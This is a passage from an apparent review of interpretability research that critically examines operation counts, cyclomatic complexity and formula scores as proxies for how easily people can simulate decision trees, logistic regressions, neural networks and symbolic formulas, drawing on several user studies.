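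McCabe wanted to replace limits on physical length, such as a maximum of 50 lines for each part of a program. A program of that length could contain 25 if-then conditions in a row, which would allow 2^25 (about 33.5 million) different paths, far more than anyone could test. Its cyclomatic complexity would be 26. McCabe advised programmers to keep each part to 10 or less, a limit he described as reasonable but "not magical".

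Slack and colleagues mention that cyclomatic complexity might capture global interpretability, the understanding of a whole model. This makes sense for a tree written as a program with one condition for each question. The tree with three questions has a complexity of 4. A balanced tree with four levels has 15 questions and a complexity of 16, which exceeds McCabe's limit even though a single run uses only four of the questions.

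Cyclomatic complexity is much less informative about logistic regression. Statements without conditions don't change it, and a logistic regression written out as one long sum has only one condition, the comparison with 0.5. Its complexity is therefore 2 whether it has two features or 1,000. The operation count under the pencil-and-paper rule rises from 9 to 2,005, which reflects the extra work of running the larger model far better.

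Even for trees, the result depends on how the program represents the model. Scikit-learn stores a tree's questions as data rather than code, and the same short loop reads them for every tree. For a single input, the loop has two conditions, one to check for a leaf and one to choose a branch, so its complexity is 3 regardless of the tree's size. Counting operations during a run avoids this problem because the loop repeats more times when the path is longer.

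Shepperd argues in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* that, for a large class of software, cyclomatic complexity is only a proxy for the number of lines of code, which often predicts better. A similar doubt applies to the operation count when all the models are of one type. For trees, 3d + 2 ranks runs in the same order as depth, and for logistic regression, 2n + 5 ranks models in the same order as the number of weights. A developer choosing between two trees, or between two logistic regressions, could use these simpler numbers and skip the tracing. The operation count can add information only when the models are of different types, such as a deep tree and a small network.

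## Does the operation count predict how well people can run a model?

For trees alone, a developer could use depth instead of the operation count, so the count is useful only if it also works across different types of model. Slack and colleagues tested the count on people, and their study is still the main evidence about it. They preregistered two hypotheses, publishing them before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They expected that, as the count rose, fewer people would get the right answer and those who did would take longer.

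### How the study worked

The 1,000 participants had at least a high school education and came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant worked on a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. They first ran each model on an input, then did a what-if task in which one feature had a slightly different value. They saw the tree as a diagram and used fill-in worksheets for the other two models. In the what-if task, the worksheets showed participants their earlier working, including any mistakes, but had no new blanks to fill in.

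The researchers made up the data so that nobody could use knowledge of a subject to guess the answer. They generated 10,000 random points whose features had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and rounded the values to whole numbers. One feature decided the correct label, which was "yes" unless that feature was negative. For three datasets, with two, four and eight features, they then rotated the points so that the label depended on a mixture of all the features. A fourth dataset had two features and no rotation. (The sample worksheet for logistic regression has five inputs, which matches none of these datasets, so the description may not be quite accurate.)

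Rotation makes little difference to a logistic regression, which can weigh all the features at once, but it makes a tree much deeper. Without rotation, a tree only has to check whether the deciding feature is negative, so a run takes 5 operations by the formula 3d + 2. After rotation, the boundary between "yes" and "no" cuts diagonally across the features. A tree that checks one feature at a time has to approximate this boundary with many small steps, and the researchers set no limit on its depth. Runs through the trees therefore ranged from short to long.

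The researchers trained every type of model on every dataset, so that no type would look easier just because its data was simpler. All the models were at least 99% accurate in tests. For each model, the researchers chose eight pairs of inputs, each with an original and a changed version. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the originals and half of the changed versions, and the change altered the correct answer in half of the pairs. A participant who guessed, or who always repeated their first answer in the what-if task, would therefore be right about half the time.

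At the end of the survey, participants said whether they had answered to the best of their ability, knowing that they would be paid either way. The survey also included a simple addition problem. The analysis covers the 930 of 1,000 participants who said yes and got the addition right. Of the 70 left out, 18 got the addition wrong, and one of those 18 also said no, so 53 people must have said no in total. Emails from participants led the researchers to think that many of those who said no had worked hard but weren't confident in their answers. Leaving them out probably removed some of the people who found the tasks hardest, which would make the results look slightly too good.

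The researchers had to run the study twice because the first version displayed some of the participants' earlier working incorrectly in the what-if task. In the second version, a fault ended the survey early for anyone who received either of two inputs for one of the trees, so there are no results for those inputs. This could have slightly unbalanced the answers for trees, but not by enough to matter. The researchers report that the first version's results matched the second's wherever they could draw conclusions from them.

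### How many people got the right answer

The table shows how many of the 930 participants gave the correct answer for each type of model.

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| What-if task | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both correct | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Someone who guessed would get each task right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

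Slack and colleagues considered 28 statistical tests, of which they report 15. Because a few of that many tests are likely to look significant by luck, they applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying each p-value by 28. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.) After this correction, participants still did significantly better than guessing on every task except the what-if task for neural networks, where the corrected p-value was 0.78. The researchers call a model locally interpretable only if people can do both tasks, so the trees and logistic regressions met their definition and the neural networks did not.

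The researchers also compared the model types. Participants did better with trees than with logistic regression or networks on both tasks, and these differences remain clearly significant after the correction. They did better with logistic regression than with networks on the what-if task and in getting both tasks right. But the study did not show that logistic regression was easier to run than a network. The difference between 592 and 556 correct answers has a corrected p-value of 1.3, which exceeds 1 because the researchers did not cap the multiplied values. The researchers suggest that the results for these two types were so close because their worksheets were very similar.

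Both negative results depend on the correction for multiple tests. Without it, the p-values would be about 0.03 for the network what-if task and 0.05 for the comparison of 592 with 556, both just under the usual threshold of 5%. The researchers were right to make the correction, but the results don't show that logistic regressions and networks are equally easy to run. The researchers also analyzed the answers for different models as if they came from different people. Comparing each person's answers across models would probably have detected smaller differences.

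The percentages overstate how many people could run the models, since some of the correct answers were guesses. Suppose that each participant either ran the model correctly or guessed with a 50% chance of being right. Then the 64% of correct answers for logistic regression would mean that only about 27% of participants ran the model correctly, even with a worksheet that set out every step, and that half of the remaining 73% guessed right. The same calculation gives 54% for trees and 20% for networks. Doing better than guessing is therefore a weak test of whether a model is simulatable.

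The what-if result for networks, which looks close to guessing, combines two groups that performed quite differently. Of the 556 people who had run the network correctly, 337 (61%) also got the what-if task right. Of the 374 who had run it incorrectly, only 162 (43%) did. One likely reason is that people in the second group were looking at their own incorrect working while predicting the effect of the change.

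### What happened as the count rose

The 15 reported tests compare people's answers with guessing or one type of model with another, so none of them tests the operation count. Slack and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses about the count, but they judged them by eye. They plotted the count against time and accuracy and drew ellipses to show how closely the quantities varied together.

The results supported the first hypothesis. Participants took longer as the operation count rose, most clearly when they were running a model. The pilot studies had suggested that the whole survey would take 20 to 30 minutes, though much longer for some people. Prolific calculated that participants in the full study earned an average of $6.37 an hour. Each participant was paid $3.50, which implies an average of about 33 minutes for all three models.

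The result for time is unsurprising, because the worksheets had a blank for nearly every step and filling in more blanks takes longer. The researchers make a similar point. They were more surprised that participants also took longer on the what-if task when the count was higher, even though they could see their earlier work. But this pattern was clearest for trees, where running the tree again is the obvious way to do the task.

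Trees were the only model type for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. In the abstracts of both this paper and their workshop paper, the researchers state that accuracy decreases as the number of operations increases, without limiting the claim to trees. But in the results sections of both, they report no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. They suggest that the operation counts for these types may have covered too small a range, or that the count may matter less for them than for trees.

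The range of counts was small. The input doesn't change the count for these model types, so datasets with two, four and eight features can give only three different counts for each type. A trend across three values would be hard to find unless it was steep.

The accuracy for each input was also noisy. There were 32 inputs for each of these two types, so about 29 people saw each one. If the true accuracy for an input were 64%, the accuracy measured in a group of 29 would typically differ from it by about nine percentage points by chance. A modest decline could easily go unnoticed in such a plot.

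Comparing the two types with each other doesn't solve the problem. The networks had higher counts than the logistic regressions, and participants ran them less accurately, as the second hypothesis predicts. But the counts for the two types don't overlap, so it's hard to separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model type, as Slack and colleagues acknowledge. The network worksheet was three pages long, and participants had to use results from one page on the next and replace negative totals with 0. Any of these differences could have lowered accuracy regardless of the number of operations.

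An experiment would need models of different types with the same count to separate the two effects. By the pencil-and-paper rule, a logistic regression with 21 features takes 47 operations, the same as a network with two features. If people did equally well on both, that would support using the count to predict how well people can run a model. The researchers could not test this because they trained every type on the same datasets to compare the types fairly, and a network always needs more operations than a logistic regression with the same features. They had planned to include a dataset with ten features, but dropped it when the pilot studies showed how long people were taking.

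An earlier paper, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), supports the finding about trees. In its survey, 69 people answered 98 questions, most of them about using or judging trees. The survey varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each split and the question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf that someone has to reach to answer. Question depth, which ranged from one to seven, mattered most to how well people did, though researchers had usually overlooked it.

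When the task is to classify one case, question depth is the length of the run, so this result fits the fall in accuracy that Slack and colleagues saw. It also suggests that path length matters more than tree size for this task. But a tree's operation count rises in step with depth, so evidence that people struggle with deeper paths supports depth and operation count equally. Nor can it show that the count works for models that do arithmetic.

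### Why more steps should lead to more mistakes

Accuracy should fall as the operation count rises, because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. If a person does each step correctly with probability 0.99, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the probability of completing n steps without a mistake is 0.99^n. The 0.99 is only an illustration, since the study did not measure how often people got individual steps wrong.

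The first two rows of the table use the counts for the short and long runs through Slack and colleagues' example tree. The last column assumes that a person who makes any mistake still has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

| Steps | Probability of no mistakes | Probability of the right yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

The probability of a run without mistakes falls by 47 percentage points between 17 and 100 steps, but the probability of a correct answer falls by 24. A study that records only the "yes" or "no" answer will therefore detect about half of the decline in runs without mistakes.

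It may detect even less, because many arithmetic mistakes don't change the answer. In Slack and colleagues' network worksheet, the first neuron has an output of 206.54. A participant might misplace the decimal point and carry 20.654 to the next page. Two neurons there use this number, and the mistake changes their totals from about −221 and −85 to about −32 and −13. The network replaces all negative totals with 0, so both neurons still have an output of 0, the final answer is still "no", and the participant gets full credit.

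Other mistakes change the answer. If the participant copies the number correctly but drops the minus sign from the weight −1.02, the total becomes about 200 instead of −221. The next page multiplies this total by 2, and the answer changes to "yes".

The input also affects how many mistakes go unnoticed, because a small mistake is more likely to change the answer when the input is near the boundary between "yes" and "no". In the what-if task, small changes to the input altered the correct answer for half of the pairs, so the original inputs in those pairs must have been fairly close to the boundary. If the researchers had scored the numbers that participants wrote in the blanks, they could have seen where participants made mistakes and whether they made more in longer runs.

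The overall results don't fit a fixed error rate per step very well. The pencil-and-paper count, averaged over the four datasets, is 13 for logistic regression and 59 for the network. The network therefore required more than four times as many steps, but participants' accuracy was only four percentage points lower. If about 27% of people ran the logistic regression without a mistake and about 20% ran the network without one, they must have got roughly 90% of the steps right for the logistic regression and 97% for the network. It is hard to see why the same people would be so much more careful with the longer worksheet.

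More likely, many participants misunderstood the worksheets, gave up or guessed, regardless of which model they had, and the others made few mistakes with either. Some mistakes may also have affected the result less in the network, because it turns negative totals into 0. If this is right, whether a person can follow the procedure at all may matter more than how many steps it has, at least for models of this size.

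### Setting a limit on the count

Slack and colleagues do not propose a limit on the operation count, and their results give little basis for choosing one, such as 100 operations, that a developer could use to reject models without testing them on people.

Accuracy declined clearly with the count only for trees, and a tree needs a path of about 33 questions to reach 100 operations. Among the other models, only the networks come near 100, so a limit of 100 might just reflect the difficulty of networks. The researchers also don't report a sudden drop in performance at any point. Without one, the choice of 100 over 60 or 200 depends on how much error and delay a developer will accept.

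A limit of 100 operations would also allow very different amounts of work for different models. A tree could have paths of up to 32 questions. By the pencil-and-paper rule, a logistic regression could have 47 features and a network like the one in the worksheet could have ten. The comparison is rough because the rule for trees also counts memory accesses, but few people would consider answering 32 yes-or-no questions as much work as doing 47 multiplications and 47 additions with decimals.

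Any such limit also depends heavily on how careful people are. Someone who gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, but at 99.9% the chance is 90%. A calculator, practice or a second attempt could easily make that much difference, and so could a better reason to be careful than a $3.50 payment, such as the one the lawyer would have when checking a client's risk score.

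### What the researchers claim

Slack and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They say their results apply to the models together with the diagrams and worksheets, not to the models alone. They also note that artificial data make the results easier to transfer to other subject areas but don't show how people would use a model in its real setting. They describe their definitions of interpretability as deliberately narrow.

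The results for trees may be too low, because the researchers avoided visualisations that might give people a higher-level understanding of the model. With a better diagram or meaningful features, people might have done better than 77%.

The worksheets for the other two types, however, told participants what to multiply and add, and in which order. People given only the weights and a formula would have had to work this out, and might have done worse. The figures also leave out participants who said they had not done their best. So 64% and 60% could be too high as well as too low.

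The researchers also make the bolder claim that the operation count lets people analyse other types of model without a user study. This would be the main benefit of a proxy, but they have the least evidence for this use. A developer who applied the count to a new type of model would have to assume that it predicts people's performance across types, and the study could not separate the effect of the count from the effects of the types themselves.

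### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or tested the operation count over a wider range. Several other experiments have asked people to run models by hand, but they compare types of model or use only one.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, asked 15 people to work out what three models would do in a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The models were a decision tree, a list of rules to try in order, and a neural network. The researchers had greatly simplified the network's weights and removed its non-linear functions to make it less frustrating to calculate, but people still took significantly longer with it than with the tree or the list. When participants saw the full network after the experiment, they consistently said they would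 have abandoned the task if they had been given that version. The researchers report completion times and ratings but not how many answers were correct.

*Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) measured accuracy as well as speed in an experiment with 20 university students. The students worked out what a decision tree and a neural network would decide in a scheduling problem, and were faster and more often correct with the tree. This agrees with Slack and colleagues' ranking of the two model types, but the analysis does not examine whether the number of operations caused the difference.

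In the closest later study, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), Paleja, Chen and colleagues recruited 34 people to calculate the outputs of models that control a simulated car. Participants worked with a tree, a neural network and a written description of the tree's rules, running each on three inputs. Each run had two outputs, one for acceleration and one for changing lanes, so the maximum score per model was six. The outputs were numbers, which should make a lucky guess less likely than in a yes-or-no task.

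People were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the network, and they were faster with both the tree and the written rules than with the network. They didn't improve with practice, and were most accurate and fastest on the first input, perhaps because they grew tired or because the first input was easier. If tiredness was the cause, a long run might be harder than you'd expect from its individual steps, since people would make more mistakes towards the end.

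Paleja and colleagues also found no significant difference between the tree and the written rules on any of their measures. This weakly supports the operation count, because the two are the same model in different forms and require the same comparisons and arithmetic to run. But 34 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. People may also take longer to find the rule that applies in the written version, and an operation count would not include that search.

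*ReShap* (2026) reports an even narrower experiment. It gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a program playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and asked them to work out its move in four situations. The experiment used only one model to keep the task simple for participants, and the paper leaves comparisons between types of model to future work.

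## Are all operations equally hard for people?

A plain operation count weights every step equally, and Slack and colleagues did not test whether people find some kinds of step harder than others. Two other research groups have looked for such differences, one by timing people as they worked through if-then rules, and the other by asking people about mathematical formulas and fitting a score to their answers.

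### Rules for feeding aliens

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines which kinds of complexity in a decision set slow people down most, so that developers can concentrate on reducing those. A developer can simplify a decision set during training by penalising the number of rules, their length or the overlap between them, but each penalty may make the predictions less accurate.

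Lage and colleagues wrote the decision sets by hand and made them about aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The rules described which foods an alien likes in which circumstances in the recipe experiments, and which drugs treat which symptoms in the clinical experiments. One rule in their technical report recommends "dairy or vegetables" if the conditions "rainy and grumpy or calm" hold. A dictionary on the screen listed the items in each category.

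Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they read some facts about an alien and recommended something that would satisfy it. In verification, they judged whether a given recommendation would satisfy it. The third was close to a what-if task. One fact changed, and participants said whether the recommendation would go from right to wrong or the reverse. They weren't told whether it was right to begin with, so they had to work out whether it was right both before and after the change.

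There were six experiments, one in each domain for each of three kinds of complexity:

- **Model size.** The decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the output of each rule had 2 or 5 terms.
- **Cognitive chunks.** The decision set had 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, each a combination of conditions such as "rainy and grumpy". An explicit chunk had a line of its own that gave it a name, and later rules used the name. An implicit chunk appeared in full wherever a rule needed it.
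- **Repeated terms.** The conditions that held for the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the decision set.

The researchers recruited 900 people, 150 for each experiment, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants had to answer three practice questions correctly, and those who failed got a second set to try. This requirement removed more than half of them, and the researchers also dropped six people who spent over five minutes on a single question. That left 367 people, with between 52 and 70 in each experiment. The results therefore describe people who were fairly good at following logical rules.

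### What psychology predicted

The researchers chose the three kinds of complexity partly from pilot studies and partly from psychology. In 1956, George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items at once in working memory, the short-term store they use while thinking. An item can be a single letter or a meaningful group of letters. Lage and colleagues give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is hard to remember as nine letters but easier as the three items CIA, FBI and NSA. A named chunk might help in the same way, since the reader can remember one concept instead of several conditions, but it also adds an idea to process. The researchers expected the benefit to be larger, so they predicted that naming chunks would save time.

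Jacob Feldman, another psychologist, found in 2000 that the difficulty of learning a concept is related to its boolean complexity, which is the length of the shortest logical expression that defines it. For example, "rainy and grumpy, or rainy and not grumpy" mentions four conditions but means the same as "rainy", so its boolean complexity is 1. "Rainy or grumpy, but not both" is harder. Its shortest form using "and", "or" and "not" is "rainy and not grumpy, or grumpy and not rainy", so its complexity is 4. Based on Feldman's result, Lage and colleagues expected people to answer more slowly when the rules had a more complex logical structure.

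Unlike the operation count, Boolean complexity is a property of the concept, not of the procedure used to evaluate it. For example, a program that runs the long version of "rainy" may check both conditions, while a person who notices the shortcut checks only one.

The prediction about repeated terms came from research on visual search. People can spot an item without searching if it differs from its neighbours in one feature, but they have to check items one by one if only a combination of features sets it apart. A reader might likewise have to check every rule that mentions a relevant condition, so more repetitions should mean more searching.

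### How many seconds each addition cost

The table gives the estimated increase in response time for each addition to the decision set. The estimates use only correct answers and adjust for how fast each participant was overall.

| Addition | Clinical (seconds) | Recipe (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One cognitive chunk | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

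Going from one chunk to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. The effect of chunks was significant in both domains. The paper's text describes the effects of lines and output terms as significant only in the recipe experiments, but the p-values in its results table are below 0.0001 for the clinical experiments and about 0.003 and 0.04 for the recipe ones. The recipe values are too large to remain significant after correction for the 66 tests in that table, so the text has probably swapped the two domains.

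These figures are not seconds per operation, because a chunk combines several conditions and a program needs several operations to evaluate it. A program that checks every rule also has to evaluate the conditions in each new line. People seem to get through an extra line much faster, probably because they can scan its conditions for a relevant word and move on if they don't find one. If so, a count that includes every rule exaggerates the effort required by rules that a person can skip.

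People were slower with explicit, named chunks than with implicit ones, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The difference was 13 seconds in the clinical experiment and 8 seconds in the recipe experiment. An operation count would often favour the explicit version. Suppose three rules use the chunk "rainy and grumpy". If the chunk is written out each time, each rule needs two checks and one "and", for a total of nine operations. If the chunk is named, the program evaluates it once, which takes three operations, and looks up the result three times, for a total of six.

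Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines made the decision set harder to scan, or that people prefer to resolve one long line than two short ones. Familiarity may be another reason. Most readers of Miller's example already know what the CIA is, whereas the participants were new to the names in the decision set and may have had to go back to the definitions. They also had the whole model on the screen, so they had less need to save memory. The researchers propose testing whether the result holds when the concept is more familiar or the model uses it more often.

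None of the additions had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty may have slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. In the pilot studies, people under time pressure preferred to guess. The study can therefore help estimate how long a run will take, but it provides little evidence of how likely each step is to go wrong.

The three kinds of complexity ranked similarly in both domains and all three tasks, although the tasks differed in difficulty. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer on the what-if questions than on simulation, depending on the experiment, and generally got more of them wrong. Their difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times. On a five-point scale, each chunk added about 0.2 points to the rating and each line 0.05.

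### A score for formulas

Decision sets involve no arithmetic, so the study can't show whether a multiplication is harder than an addition. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked people about mathematical formulas instead. They advertised an online survey to students and staff at their institutes and on Reddit and Twitter. In about 35 days, 334 people answered eight questions each, giving 2,672 answers.

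Half of the questions tested simulatability. In one, people had to choose which of four numbers was closest to the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is cos(3.14), which is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. In others, they had to pick the right graph for a formula. The other half of the questions tested decomposability, Lipton's term for whether the parts of a model make sense. For these, people had to say how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it always has a defined value.

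A program generated the 1,000 formulas at random from up to four variables, a few constants, and the operations +, −, ×, ÷, powers, square roots, sine and cosine. For each question, people also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers grouped answers about formulas with similar structure and multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then fitted a linear model to these products, expressed as percentages:

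score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5nₒ − 3.4nₙₐₒ − 4.5nₙₐₒ꜀

A higher score means an easier formula. The symbols have these meanings:

- ℓ is the size of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation.
- nₒ is the number of operations.
- nₙₐₒ is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sine or a square root. The arithmetic ones are +, −, × and ÷.
- nₙₐₒ꜀ is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation applies directly to the result of another, as in sin(cos(x)).

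Three formulas with three operations each show what the weights do:

| Formula | ℓ | nₒ | nₙₐₒ | nₙₐₒ꜀ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 76.2 |
| sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 69.8 |
| sin(cos(x₁)) + x₂ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 65.3 |

For the last formula, the calculation is 79.1 − 1.0 − 1.5 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 65.3. A plain operation count is the same for all three formulas, and a count of size makes the first one look hardest.

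It is somewhat unclear how to count nₙₐₒ꜀. The 2020 paper describes it as a number of consecutive compositions, but Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, call the corresponding feature the "maximum length" of such compositions. If a sine on its own counts as a composition of length 1, the second formula scores 65.3 and the third 60.8, which leaves the order of the three formulas unchanged.

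Under these weights, adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it increases the size by two and the number of operations by one. Applying a sine to a variable lowers the score by 4.1 points, and applying a cosine to that sine lowers it by another 8.6. An addition and a division count the same, however, even though Turing counted a division as two multiplications and most people would find multiplication or division harder than addition.

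### How far to trust the weights

The researchers merged answers for formulas with the same four values and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which reduced 2,672 answers to 73 data points. The fitted model explains about half of the variation between these groups (R² of about 0.5), and its average error is 26%. That error is large compared with the 10.9 points between the easiest and hardest formulas in the table, so the score is a poor way to compare any two formulas.

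Virgolin and colleagues also pooled the two kinds of question, assuming that both measure interpretability equally well. Only the simulatability questions resemble computing a formula's output. Square roots and sines may be especially hard when the question is whether a formula always has a value or stays within limits, so pooling could have made the weights for non-arithmetic operations too high for someone who only wants to compute an output.

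Multiplying by confidence causes a similar problem. If 80% of people answer correctly with an average confidence of 0.75, the product is 60%. It would rise to 80% if the same people became fully confident, even though nobody had become better at running the formula. The products therefore don't show how many people can run the formula correctly.

The survey also made sines and cosines easier in some questions and harder in others than they would be in practice. In the example above, anyone who remembers the cosine of π needs no further calculation. Most other values are hard to work out by hand but take a single key press on a calculator, so the right weight for a sine depends on whether the person running the model has one.

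The score is also unreliable for larger models. In a weighted sum, each extra feature adds a variable, a weight, a multiplication and an addition, which together lower the score by 1.8 points. A weighted sum of 45 features would score about −1, which is impossible for a product of two numbers between 0 and 1. A patient person with a calculator could still run a logistic regression of that size, though it would be tedious.

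### Searching for formulas with the score

Virgolin and colleagues fitted the score to use it in symbolic regression. Their program used genetic programming, which starts from random formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. The two goals were a small prediction error and a good interpretability score. The program returned the formulas for which no other formula was better on one goal without being worse on the other. For comparison, they ran the same search with small formula size as a goal instead of the interpretability score.

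They ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 datasets, ranked each resulting set of formulas from most to least accurate, and compared formulas of the same rank. Near the top of the ranking, the score-based search had significantly smaller error on new data for nine of the datasets. Its formulas were often longer but contained fewer functions such as sines and logarithms.

Equal rank does not mean equal difficulty, though. On the Airfoil dataset, the typical formula from the score-based search had 13 components and an error of 0.519, while the one from the size-based search had 5 components and an error of 0.586. The longer formula was more accurate but also harder according to the score, with a penalty of 5.5 points against 2.3 for the shorter one.

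Virgolin and colleagues attribute the better accuracy mainly to diversity. The score depends on four features instead of one, so more kinds of formula can survive from one round to the next, and the search is less likely to settle too early on a poor solution. Many scores with four features would have this benefit, including bad measures of difficulty. The researchers looked at some of the resulting formulas and judged them to be as easy to interpret as the others or easier, but they did not ask people to work through them.

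### Later uses of the score

The score is a built-in option in *pyNSGP*, the search program that Virgolin and colleagues released. It also became a starting point for personalised scores. In the 2021 system, users repeatedly saw two formulas and clicked on the one they found more interpretable, while a neural network learned to predict their choices and guided the search. The system first trained the network on 100 random formulas rated by the fixed score, so that its initial predictions would not be random. In experiments, the 61 participants tended to prefer the formulas found with their own feedback to those found with a fixed measure.

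A follow-up, *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024), had the opposite result. In a blind test, 42 students on average preferred formulas found with the fixed score or with plain size to the personalised ones. The students had given only about 50 rounds of feedback, half as many as in the earlier study, and the network learned from a more general description of each formula. Both studies measured which formulas people liked, which need not be the ones they could work through correctly. Nadizar and colleagues also mention that Custode and Iacca adopted the fixed score in 2023.

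The score did less well in a more direct comparison of measures. In *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming*, Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues (2023) ran searches on six datasets with eight measures, including the score, formula size and the number of operations. They then chose the most interpretable formulas, considering accuracy and whether the formula used important features. None of the formulas they chose came from searches using the fixed score. Searches that used its four components as separate goals produced the best or joint best formula on four datasets, and searches that used the plain number of operations did so on three.

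These choices cast doubt on the particular way the score combines its components. But the researchers made the choices themselves, so they are not evidence of how well other people could run the formulas. Brotto Rebuli and colleagues also object that the score ignores how many different features a formula uses and treats all non-arithmetic operations alike.

Most later work on symbolic regression has not used the survey's weights. *GESR* (2026), a search method, still measures complexity by counting a formula's nodes, which are its variables, constants and operations. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports node count alongside the number of operations, the number of distinct variables and the depth of nesting. *SymbolNet* (2024) gives every node a weight of 1 but warns that this may not hold everywhere, because a tangent may take many more clock cycles than a sine on some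 chips. The same caution applies to people with different tools.

Some researchers weight operations unequally. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) assigns 1 to variables, constants, addition, subtraction and multiplication, 2 to division and squaring, 3 to sine and cosine, and 4 to exponentials, logarithms and square roots. *FrontierCS* (2025), a set of test problems for AI systems, assigns 2 to operations with two inputs, such as addition, and 1 to those with one, such as sine. The table applies these rules to the three earlier formulas. A higher number means a harder formula.

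| Rule | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ | sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) | sin(cos(x₁)) + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of nodes | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| *FrontierCS* | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Weights from 1 to 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Points lost in the survey score | 2.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |

Depending on the rule, the plain sum is either the hardest or the easiest of the three formulas. Only the survey score differs between the last two. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) says that the rules of one earlier alternative to counting size "seem arbitrary". Any weights not derived from people's performance seem arbitrary too.

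### What a weighted count would need

A weighted operation count would multiply the number of steps of each kind by a weight and add the results. The weights could greatly change how different types of model compare. For example, the 32-question tree path and the 47-feature logistic regression both fit under an unweighted limit of 100 operations. If a person needs 2 seconds for a yes-or-no question, 5 for an addition and 10 for a multiplication, the tree path takes about a minute, while the additions and multiplications for the logistic regression take nearly 12 minutes.

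These times are invented, and neither study provides real ones. Lage and colleagues measured time in seconds, but for chunks, lines and terms. Virgolin and colleagues covered arithmetic, but their unit combines correctness with confidence, and their score gives multiplication and addition the same weight. Researchers would have to time people on each kind of step that trees, regressions and networks require, and record mistakes too, since a step can be quick but easy to get wrong. They would also have to keep the conditions constant, because a calculator changes how hard it is to compute a sine, and a different layout of the same rules changed response times by 8 to 13 seconds.

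Even good weights for individual operations might not be enough to measure how hard a formula is for people. The formulas sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) and sin(cos(x₁)) + x₂ each contain one sine, one cosine and one addition, so adding up the weights gives both the same total. If nesting makes the second formula harder, the count needs an extra term for nesting, as the survey score has.

The weighted count would then need to be tested by having people simulate models of different types that have equal counts. The plain count has not been tested this way. The test should exclude any models used to set the weights.

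## How is simulation cost measured without asking people?

Many researchers who want a simple model score models by the number of operations in a run, or by model size, without waiting for better evidence that these measures predict what people can simulate. Some compute the score after training to compare finished models. Others include it in training to favor models that take few operations to run.

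### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

An early example of the second approach is tree regularization, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced two years before Slack and colleagues proposed the operation count. Regularization means adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, usually to keep the weights small. Wu and colleagues instead penalised a network according to how long a decision tree that imitates it would take to run. Training looks for the weights W that minimise

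λ Ω(W) + Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ)

The sum covers the training examples, and the loss measures how far the network's output ŷₙ is from the correct answer yₙ. Ω(W) is the penalty, and λ sets how much simplicity counts against accuracy. The penalty takes three steps to compute:

1. Run the network on a set of reference inputs and record its yes-or-no outputs.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those outputs.
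3. Count the questions that each input passes through in the tree, and take the average.

This average is the tree's average path length. By the formula 3d + 2, the tree's average operation count is three times that length plus two, so reducing one reduces the other.

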